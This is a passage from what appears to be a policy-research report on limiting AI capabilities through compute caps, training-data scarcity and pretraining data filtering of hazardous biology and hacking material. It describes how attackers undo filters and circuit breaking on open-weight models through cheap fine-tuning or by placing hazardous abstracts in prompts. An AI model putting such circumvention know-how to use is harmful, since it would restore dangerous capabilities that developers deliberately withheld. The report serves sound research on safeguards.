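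The price of reaching a given level of performance at inference is also falling. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Its tokens are more expensive, so Epoch AI estimates that the total price fell only roughly threefold in those eight months. It estimates that such prices generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Part of this decline comes from better-trained models, so a strict cap on training would probably slow it.

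### A capped model run for longer

Suppose a law caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and a developer trains the 91-billion-parameter model at that limit. The developer uses it to search for a certain kind of software flaw, and a test program can confirm whether an attempt has found one. The model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, each 10,000 tokens long. A rival not bound by the cap uses 10^26 FLOP to train a 913-billion-parameter model that succeeds on half of its attempts. These success rates are invented, but the amounts of compute follow from the formulas.

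One attempt by the capped model takes 2 × (9.1 × 10^10) × 10^4, or about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP. Making 500 attempts gives it a 99% chance of at least one success and takes 9 × 10^17 FLOP. Eight H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed would finish in about 20 minutes. The larger model needs seven attempts for the same chance, but each takes ten times as much compute, so it uses about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP. The capped developer therefore uses seven times as much compute on each task.

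Training the weaker model took 9.9 × 10^25 fewer FLOP, however, so it would have to do well over 100 million such tasks before the extra inference used up that saving. A company serving the public could reach that number, but an intelligence agency looking for a few hundred flaws never would. For a small number of valuable tasks, running the weaker model for longer uses much less compute in total.

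The result depends heavily on the success rate. If the task has 20 steps and the capped model gets each one right half the time, it needs nearly 5 million attempts for a 99% chance of success. That takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP per task, or a day on 1,000 H100s at the same speed. With a slightly lower success rate per step, the compute required soon becomes prohibitive. A scaffold that could test each step would reduce it to almost nothing.

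Checking candidate solutions can take more work than generating them. A computer can test thousands of candidate programs an hour, but testing 500 candidate recipes for a chemical requires a laboratory. Extra inference therefore weakens a training cap most in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, where computers can check answers quickly, and least where each attempt requires a physical experiment.

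### Which limits reach RL and inference

A cap on pretraining compute alone would leave RL unrestricted and give developers a strong reason to move compute into it. A cap on all the compute used to develop a model would limit RL, provided it also counted the compute used to produce any existing weights the developer started from. Even a cap on total training compute has to be fairly low to have much effect. Kaplan, as 机器之心 reports, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, because training methods are improving very quickly and AI research is becoming more productive. He adds that developers still need a great deal of compute for experiments and synthetic data. A limit on single runs can miss much of that compute.

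Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the total compute that a company spends on improving capabilities. They would rather mistakenly count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. Companies would find it much harder to avoid this limit by moving compute between stages of development, but inspectors would need to know how a company used its chips, as well as how many it had.

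Training thresholds almost entirely fail to cover inference. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that laws based on the scale of pretraining would fit poorly with models that improve by reasoning for longer. Ansari compared the European Union's threshold, the since-revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none of them imposes any duty related to inference.

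Limits on chips affect inference because running a model for millions of users takes many chips. These limits can keep a country from deploying advanced AI widely or from running thousands of research agents at once, but they do little to constrain a small group with one server and a copy of the weights. Cloud companies could monitor or restrict heavy use. Ansari reviewed 20 inference controls and found that 15 already have commercially available technology to support them, but he rated none as adequate against a capable state running its own models.

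## Whether the overall supply of training data is a limit

A shortage of training data might hold AI back even where nobody limits compute, because human text is finite and authors and publishers have sued to keep their work out of training. A cap on compute alone leaves developers free to train on any text they can get.

A dataset can have too few tokens (quantity), teach a model little per token (quality), or leave out some subject or skill (coverage). Adding more of the same text does not improve coverage, so a model trained only on Victorian sermons would learn fluent English but no Python, even from a trillion tokens.

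### How much better data has contributed

Patel and Han combined old and new training methods with old and new data to separate the gains from each. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of text and one published training recipe, which includes details such as network design and optimiser settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

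They trained models on compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, including all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. The gains from the oldest versions to the newest, measured at 10^19 FLOP, were 12.0× from data and 3.7× from models, or 1.51× and 1.24× a year.

The newest recipe and text together gained only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44×. At 1.57× a year, required compute would take ten years to fall a hundredfold, rather than the seven it would take at the multiplied rate. The gains therefore seem to overlap, although Patel and Han found little sign of overlap in the benchmark scores, where separate effects for recipe and text explained 88% of the variation.

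The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han think such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. On a programming test, the models trained on the Pile might well have done better.

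These runs were tiny. Llama 3.1-405B took nearly four million times as much compute as the largest of them. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, and a large one may benefit much less. The experiment also largely fails to measure what Patel and Han consider the main contribution of better methods, making large runs possible at all. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and much of model research has gone into pushing back those limits. The 3.7× therefore probably understates what methods have contributed at the frontier. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a higher estimate of algorithmic progress at fixed data and model size, around 1.6× a year.

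Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the 12.0× doesn't come mainly from new sources of text either. There is a limit to how much developers can gain by choosing better pages from the same archive, and they may reach it sooner if automated AI researchers test which pages work best.

### Quality and quantity at different scales

Filtering raises the average quality of the text but discards most of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested when this is worthwhile. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes, often with many passes over the same text.

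The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model. Mohri and colleagues suggest that such text still contains some information because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", remain in the same document.

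Unfiltered text outperforms filtered text only when training uses a great deal of compute. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens gives an estimate that an unfiltered, 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would outperform a moderately filtered one at around 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. For now, developers still have good reason to filter. The result also suggests that a developer under a compute cap would gain more from better text than from more of it, and that a shortage of text would mostly hurt developers with enormous amounts of compute.

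### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projected that language models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

Leading developers now rarely publish how much text they train on. Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 5% of the estimated stock. Some developers run out of compute before they run out of data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of 16.2 trillion candidate tokens, far more than the project had the compute and time to use.

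A rough calculation shows when text might run out. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take

C ≈ 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP,

or over 50 times the largest known run. At fivefold growth a year, compute would increase that much in about two and a half years. But developers often train smaller models on much more text, because these are cheaper to run. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter in one of their projections, following DeepSeek's V4. At that ratio, a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP would use the entire stock, and that is less than twice the largest known run.

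A shortage of text would waste compute before it stopped progress. A developer with 10^27 FLOP but only 5.8 trillion tokens, a tenth of the optimal amount for that compute, could spend the spare compute on a larger model. By the refitted scaling law, its loss would be 1.872, compared with 1.859 if it had enough text. A developer with plenty of text could reach 1.872 with about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the shortage wastes roughly four fifths of the compute. A single pass over the 5.8 trillion tokens could not bring the loss below 1.862, however large the model.

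The developer could also make several passes over the text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured in 2023 how much this helps. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first, training on the repeated text is worth about as much as training once on

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

distinct tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, almost as good as having four times as much. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Each pass costs as much compute as the first, so repetition becomes an increasingly expensive substitute for new text.

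### Synthetic text and self-play

Developers can have models write more text, but a model cannot add facts about the world that it never learned. It can, however, present existing knowledge in a form that is easier to learn from. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Microsoft researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens of carefully filtered web text and textbook-style material written by GPT-3.5. The model solved half the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. GPT-3.5 had learned from far more text, so the small model still depended indirectly on a large body of human writing.

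Synthetic text also needs checking. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on another model's output readily pick up its quirks and statistical anomalies unless developers filter that output. Rare facts are also easily lost. If a fact appears in one in a million of the documents a model writes, a collection of a million of them has a 37% chance of leaving it out. Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents this loss.

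Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can enlarge a dataset without hurting performance. They have no particular reason to think it can't, but they consider the question crucial because progress in pretraining could stall if the gains are small. They would like someone to compare rewriting a small, excellent dataset with training on the original more times.

Self-play avoids the need for human examples in some games. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started from random moves and the rules of chess. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours and became stronger than Stockfish, then a leading chess program. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so compute replaced human data. This worked because software can apply the rules of chess perfectly, every game has a clear result, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

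Language models cannot start from nothing in this way because they need pretraining before they can earn any reward, as *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* also notes. After pretraining, they can generate much of their own experience. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 without imitating another model's outputs, and it is competitive with models of similar size in science, mathematics and coding.

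Such training still needs tasks, but software can produce these too. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a method that plants bugs in real programs so that existing tests fail, then has a model repair them. The method produced over 50,000 tasks from 128 codebases. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

Training on more tasks does not always produce a better model. *HybridResearcher* (2026), a paper on research agents, reports that a model trained on a small selected set of tasks scored 27.2%, while one trained on the full pool of 21,000 scored 21.0%. In the selected set, 71% of the groups of attempts had enough variation in reward for the model to learn from, compared with 38% in the full pool. The best training tasks are hard for the model but not impossible.

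These substitutes, like extra inference, work best where a computer can check the result. Practice might improve a model's reasoning about a drug, but someone still has to observe its effects on patients.

### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on text written before a certain date provide the closest test of how far a model's abilities can go beyond its data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, using about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and compute on recent web text.

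The old-text model, talkie, did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on average, but removing questions that made no sense from a 1930 perspective roughly halved the gap. Poor transcription may explain some of the rest. In separate experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

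In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1913 or earlier and compared it with talkie and two modern models. ARC-Easy tests grade-school science, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. For the last column, they removed HellaSwag questions that needed modern knowledge and rewrote some of the others in the style of the 1800s.

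| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in old style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-4B leads talkie by 16 points on the original HellaSwag but by less than 2 on the rewritten version. Much of the apparent gap in everyday reasoning therefore comes from the style of the questions. The gap on science questions is harder to attribute to style, though ARC-Easy has no rewritten version for comparison.

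Programming is a stricter test, because nobody had built an electronic computer by 1930. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and smaller old-text models a few Python functions as examples, then up to 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The old-text models did far worse than models trained on web text, and their correct solutions were all single lines or small changes to an example. Given a function that encoded text by shifting each letter forward five places, for instance, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The old-text models' performance rose slowly with training compute. Sloan (2026) observes in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* that a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, whereas talkie mostly can't.

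One developer fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of agents working through SWE-smith tasks. The result, *talkie-1930-coder*, solved 4.48% of the problems in a version of SWE-bench Verified. The modern twin, also fine-tuned on SWE-smith material, solved 5.75%, according to Featherless AI's *talkie-web-coder*. The difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the two scores, so fine-tuning had supplied most of what the old text lacked, at least for programming at this level.

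Both scores are extremely low by current standards. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best agents had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. The twins might differ much more if both were larger and more capable. The fine-tuning records probably also contain a lot of modern knowledge, since a larger modern model generated them for the same developer's earlier project, *mini-coder*. Even so, the comparison suggests that restricting the bulk of pretraining text may not prevent a model from gaining a skill, because a comparatively small specialised collection could be enough to teach it later.

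### Whether anyone can withhold bulk text

Keeping text out of a training collection is difficult even for people who control the whole collection and want to succeed. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the final model contained information about Germany's division after the Second World War. TypewriterLM contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to journals and other series that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first volume, so later volumes passed the date filter. A government would face the harder job of policing developers who want to keep the text.

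Developers around the world already have copies of Common Crawl, so deleting the original archive would mainly inconvenience newcomers. Copyright law could make using those copies illegal, but even a complete ban on copyrighted text would leave a substantial amount of text available. The language model talkie, for example, was pretrained entirely on text that is out of copyright in the United States (Willison, 2026). Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of such text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would support a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about the size of GPT-3's. Today's frontier models are far ahead of that, so a ban that every country enforced could greatly limit capabilities.

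Courts have not imposed anything like that. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use and that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. The judge also ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any models.

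The ruling gave developers more reason to use legally acquired text but didn't make that text scarce. If a second-hand book costs $10 and contains 100,000 tokens, a million books would supply 100 billion tokens for $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. A large AI company can easily afford that, but most university groups can't. Other courts may rule more strictly, and publishers may charge much more for licences. Developers could then move some training to places with looser rules, such as Japan, which has had a broad exception for data analysis since 2019.

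Unpublished text is easier to withhold, and there is a great deal of it. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that stored email contains around 1,200 trillion tokens and stored instant messages 650 trillion, each more than twice the estimated stock of usable public text. Companies that run email and messaging services hold much of this text, and privacy laws or customers' objections could keep it out of training.

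## Leaving out chosen data to prevent chosen capabilities

Data filtering means leaving one subject out of the training data and keeping everything else. The usual aim is to block a single dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, without weakening the model in other ways. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Someone who downloads them can delete a separate safety filter or train away the model's refusals, but cannot bring out knowledge that the model never acquired.

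### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest public test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch with the same design and amount of text, but removed text related to biological threats from some of the training sets. Any large difference between the finished models therefore had to come from the missing text.

The filter had two stages. First, an existing language model compiled a blocklist of about 6,000 terms from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology, and software searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous material. Running the classifier took about 0.83%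 as much compute as training a model, and the whole filtering job took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a strict filter and a milder one. The strict filter discarded every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final part. The milder filter used the classifier in the final part only, which reduced the share discarded there to 5.0%. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

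The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is fairly harmless but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original test. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and scored well below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version.

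Scores for other knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the work, reports that the strict filter slightly lowered scores on the broad MMLU test. The team had expected discarding about a tenth of the data to do more damage, and came to think that developers are more likely to remove too little than too much.

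To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered one at the end. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, failed after much less training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

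However, an attack of this length is cheap. It uses about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining did, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $50 of chip time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect suitable data to be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. That seems right for secret or unpublished knowledge, but it is less convincing for published papers, which an attacker could find with a classifier much like the one used to remove them.

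Filtering also failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guess, but with the right abstract in front of them they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. This is the case of the model with the medical textbook, and any model that can search the web may be in the same position. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence held when the researchers combined abstracts with fine-tuning. (O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model.)

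The researchers also tried replacing the hazardous papers with versions full of errors, hoping false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no clear benefit, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering by document and by token

The results depend heavily on how well a filter finds the relevant text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would give 25%), so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. Tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose showed no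 significant loss. The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and Anthropic chose a filter setting that preserved ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. Classifying documents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, was the most accurate method on their test documents but too expensive for the whole training set. When they used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the trained model had slightly more weapons knowledge than with no filtering. They suspect that the model-generated test documents were too unlike real web pages. A classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter works, and testing the filter requires training a model on the filtered data.

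Removing whole documents is also imprecise, because a long and otherwise harmless page can contain one revealing sentence. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier used the surrounding words to decide, for instance, whether "virus" referred to a disease or a computer program. The training software then replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder.

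The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead made this fraction about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology and did no worse in less related subjects. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same refusal training it refused twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to recognise when a subject was missing from its training data.

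The factor of 7,000 applies to training on general text, of which medicine is a small part. An attacker can restore the missing knowledge much faster by fine-tuning only on medical text, and so would not need 7,000 times as much compute.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Another approach is to train on the dangerous material but store what the model learns from it in separate weights that can be removed later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved about 2–3% of the components in each layer for biology. Training on an article labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved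 weights to zero.

This method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general performance, but an ordinary model could have reached that performance with about 5% less compute.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With filtering, the whole network would have trained on all of that text. With reserved weights, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about a million tokens of it. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, they also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

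*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. One 800-million-parameter model had a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module left the model with about as little knowledge of that subject as if the subject's data had been filtered out of its training. One training run gives 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of modules, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

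When the researchers removed half the labels, GRAM again did better than filtering, but it was far from completely removing the model's ability in the deleted subjects. On those subjects, the GRAM model performed as well as the unfiltered model had after 60% of its training, while the filtered model matched the unfiltered model at 85%.

These methods have to start with pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already learned it. Deleting those parts left much of the knowledge behind, and the researchers needed a further cleanup to remove it.

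### How much training undoes a filter

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo. They removed medical documents from the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model treated this way had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model that had only been filtered. The ratio between the two grew with model size, from 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest.

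A tenth of a million tokens is about one book, which makes plain filtering look almost useless. Other studies found it far more durable:

| Study | Model size | Subject left out | Measure of recovery | Further training needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology | Loss on Wikipedia articles | 85–92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
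| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Multiple-choice questions | More than 305 million tokens |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured capability. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it was not especially good at predicting medical papers. A filtered model could catch up quickly by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of articles, so the filtered model had more to learn to match it. Answering hard questions requires knowing facts, which take longer to learn than a writing style.

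Filtering consistently withstands more fine-tuning than unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In the Wikipedia experiment, an unlearned model recovered in 50 fine-tuning steps, while the filtered models took 325 to 350. But resistance at these levels would not stop an attacker with a good dataset and a few hundred dollars.

### Larger models and released models

A filter that works for a small model might fail for a large one, because larger models learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same holds for dangerous documents that a filter misses, larger models will need more accurate filters.

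In measurements so far, filtering has limited larger models more than smaller ones. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and left text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp out of some of the training sets. On those subjects, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. Larger filtered models also recovered less when fine-tuned on the same amount of text, half a million tokens. The researchers suggest that small models improve at every subject mainly by learning general features of language, which filtering doesn't remove, while larger models have already learned those features, so more of their improvement comes from knowledge of the subject.

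This gap is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, and a government worried about a fixed level of danger would care about this absolute ability. The largest of these models took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, less than 1/100,000 of the largest known training run, so the trend could easily change at the scale of frontier models.

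Released models provide little evidence. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the weapons-related filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe this filtering as ineffective, but add that developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons. Halving a dataset would probably have little effect, since half the papers on a subject usually contain most of its important facts.

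Other developers have done less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing adult content and personal data from a new model's training text and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

### Facts, know-how and reasoning

Someone attempting a dangerous scientific project would need facts, know-how and general reasoning, and filtering training data affects these three very differently. A baker, for example, needs facts such as the right proportion of water to flour, and know-how such as judging by touch when dough is ready. If she changes her flour and the bread stops rising, she needs general reasoning to work out why.

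Leaving out data works best for removing factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. They contrast this with tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests, which require no special information. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise toxicity.

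Know-how is harder to assess. WMDP-Bio mostly tests factual knowledge, so a low score does not show that a model would be unhelpful in a laboratory. Much practical skill in biology is the same whatever the purpose. Anyone growing cells has to keep them alive and uncontaminated, whether they want to make a vaccine or cause harm. A filter that preserves ordinary biology will preserve written advice on such problems. However, some know-how has never been written down, so even an unfiltered model may lack it.

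Filtering out a single subject is not meant to affect general reasoning, and tests of general ability suggest that it doesn't. Filtered models did so well once they had the right abstract because they lacked only the facts and could read, compare and draw conclusions as well as before.

It is hard to decide how much data to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while filtering out a narrow topic tends not to. A model trained on most of virology may be able to infer a small missing part, but removing all of virology leaves legitimate users without the model's help in that field.

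### Whether a model can rebuild missing facts

Even a filter that removes everything it targets leaves hints in other documents. A history book might mention that an experiment succeeded, a supplier's catalogue might list what it used, and a safety manual might warn against one of the steps. A model that reasons well enough could perhaps combine these hints to work out what the filter removed.

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and one city that the training text never named. Afterwards, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more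 complicated patterns.

The model's task in the city experiment was much easier than reconstructing a subject that had been filtered out of its training data. Every training example was a clue to the same hidden fact, whereas clues to a filtered subject would be rare and scattered. The model also already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to what it knew.

A second experiment from 2024 shows one of the limits. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. When asked where the person's spouse was born, the models failed if they had to answer immediately but often succeeded if they reasoned in writing first. Since then, models have become much better at reasoning in writing, and their ability to reason without writing has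 also grown as pretraining has improved. Both experiments therefore probably understate what current models can infer. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether dangerous capabilities could emerge from data that a filter has approved.

Whether a model can work out a fact missing from its training data also depends on the kind of fact. A mathematical proof follows from its assumptions, and AI models have now solved long-standing open problems, so deleting a proof from the training data would not keep it from them for long. But finding out how a particular virus behaves in a particular animal requires doing an experiment or reading about one, because reasoning alone can only show that some answers are more likely than others.

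Errors compound when a model has to infer several missing facts, as they do in tasks with many steps. A model that infers each of ten missing facts correctly 70% of the time gets all ten right less than 3% of the time, but one that is right 95% of the time on each fact gets all ten right about 60% of the time. A filter could therefore be very useful against a model that reasons moderately well and fail against one that reasons somewhat better.

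A reader asked Roland's team whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The team replied that a company running its own model could watch for users who supply large amounts of virology text, and that processing all that text would at least require more compute. The compute requirement applies to any model, but monitoring does not help with open-weight models, because no company sees what their users type.

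### Biology compared with hacking

Hazardous biology suits filtering because it is a small and fairly distinct part of what people write. Most documents that mention biology have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, and most chatbot users never ask about them. The boundary is still blurred. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

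Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. Suppose that a program copies a user's text into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the text fits. Both a programmer fixing this mistake and an attacker exploiting it have to understand it. Removing hacking tutorials from the training data would take away some terminology and known tricks, but a model that can work out what code does could still find the flaw. To prevent that, a developer might have to remove programming material altogether. Code made up 17% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3, and writing code is one of the most valuable uses of AI models.

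Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to prevent a capability by leaving out data. A model can practise hacking without reading about it, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test program worked. OpenAI has also associated transformative ability in cybersecurity with a general level of pretraining loss, which suggests that this ability comes largely from a model's overall strength rather than from one collection of documents.

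GRAM included a cybersecurity module, but it was trained on academic papers about security, and ordinary code stayed in the main network. Roland and colleagues tested how well the model predicted such papers after they deleted the module. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding software flaws. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from useful ones when they overlap heavily. Casper and colleagues likewise cite offensive hacking and defensive security as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can work.

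### Models trained on biological sequences

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of human language. Protein language models train on the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, and scientists use them to predict how proteins will behave. These models are usually small and open-weight. Developers have already filtered the training data of some biological models as a safeguard. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins.

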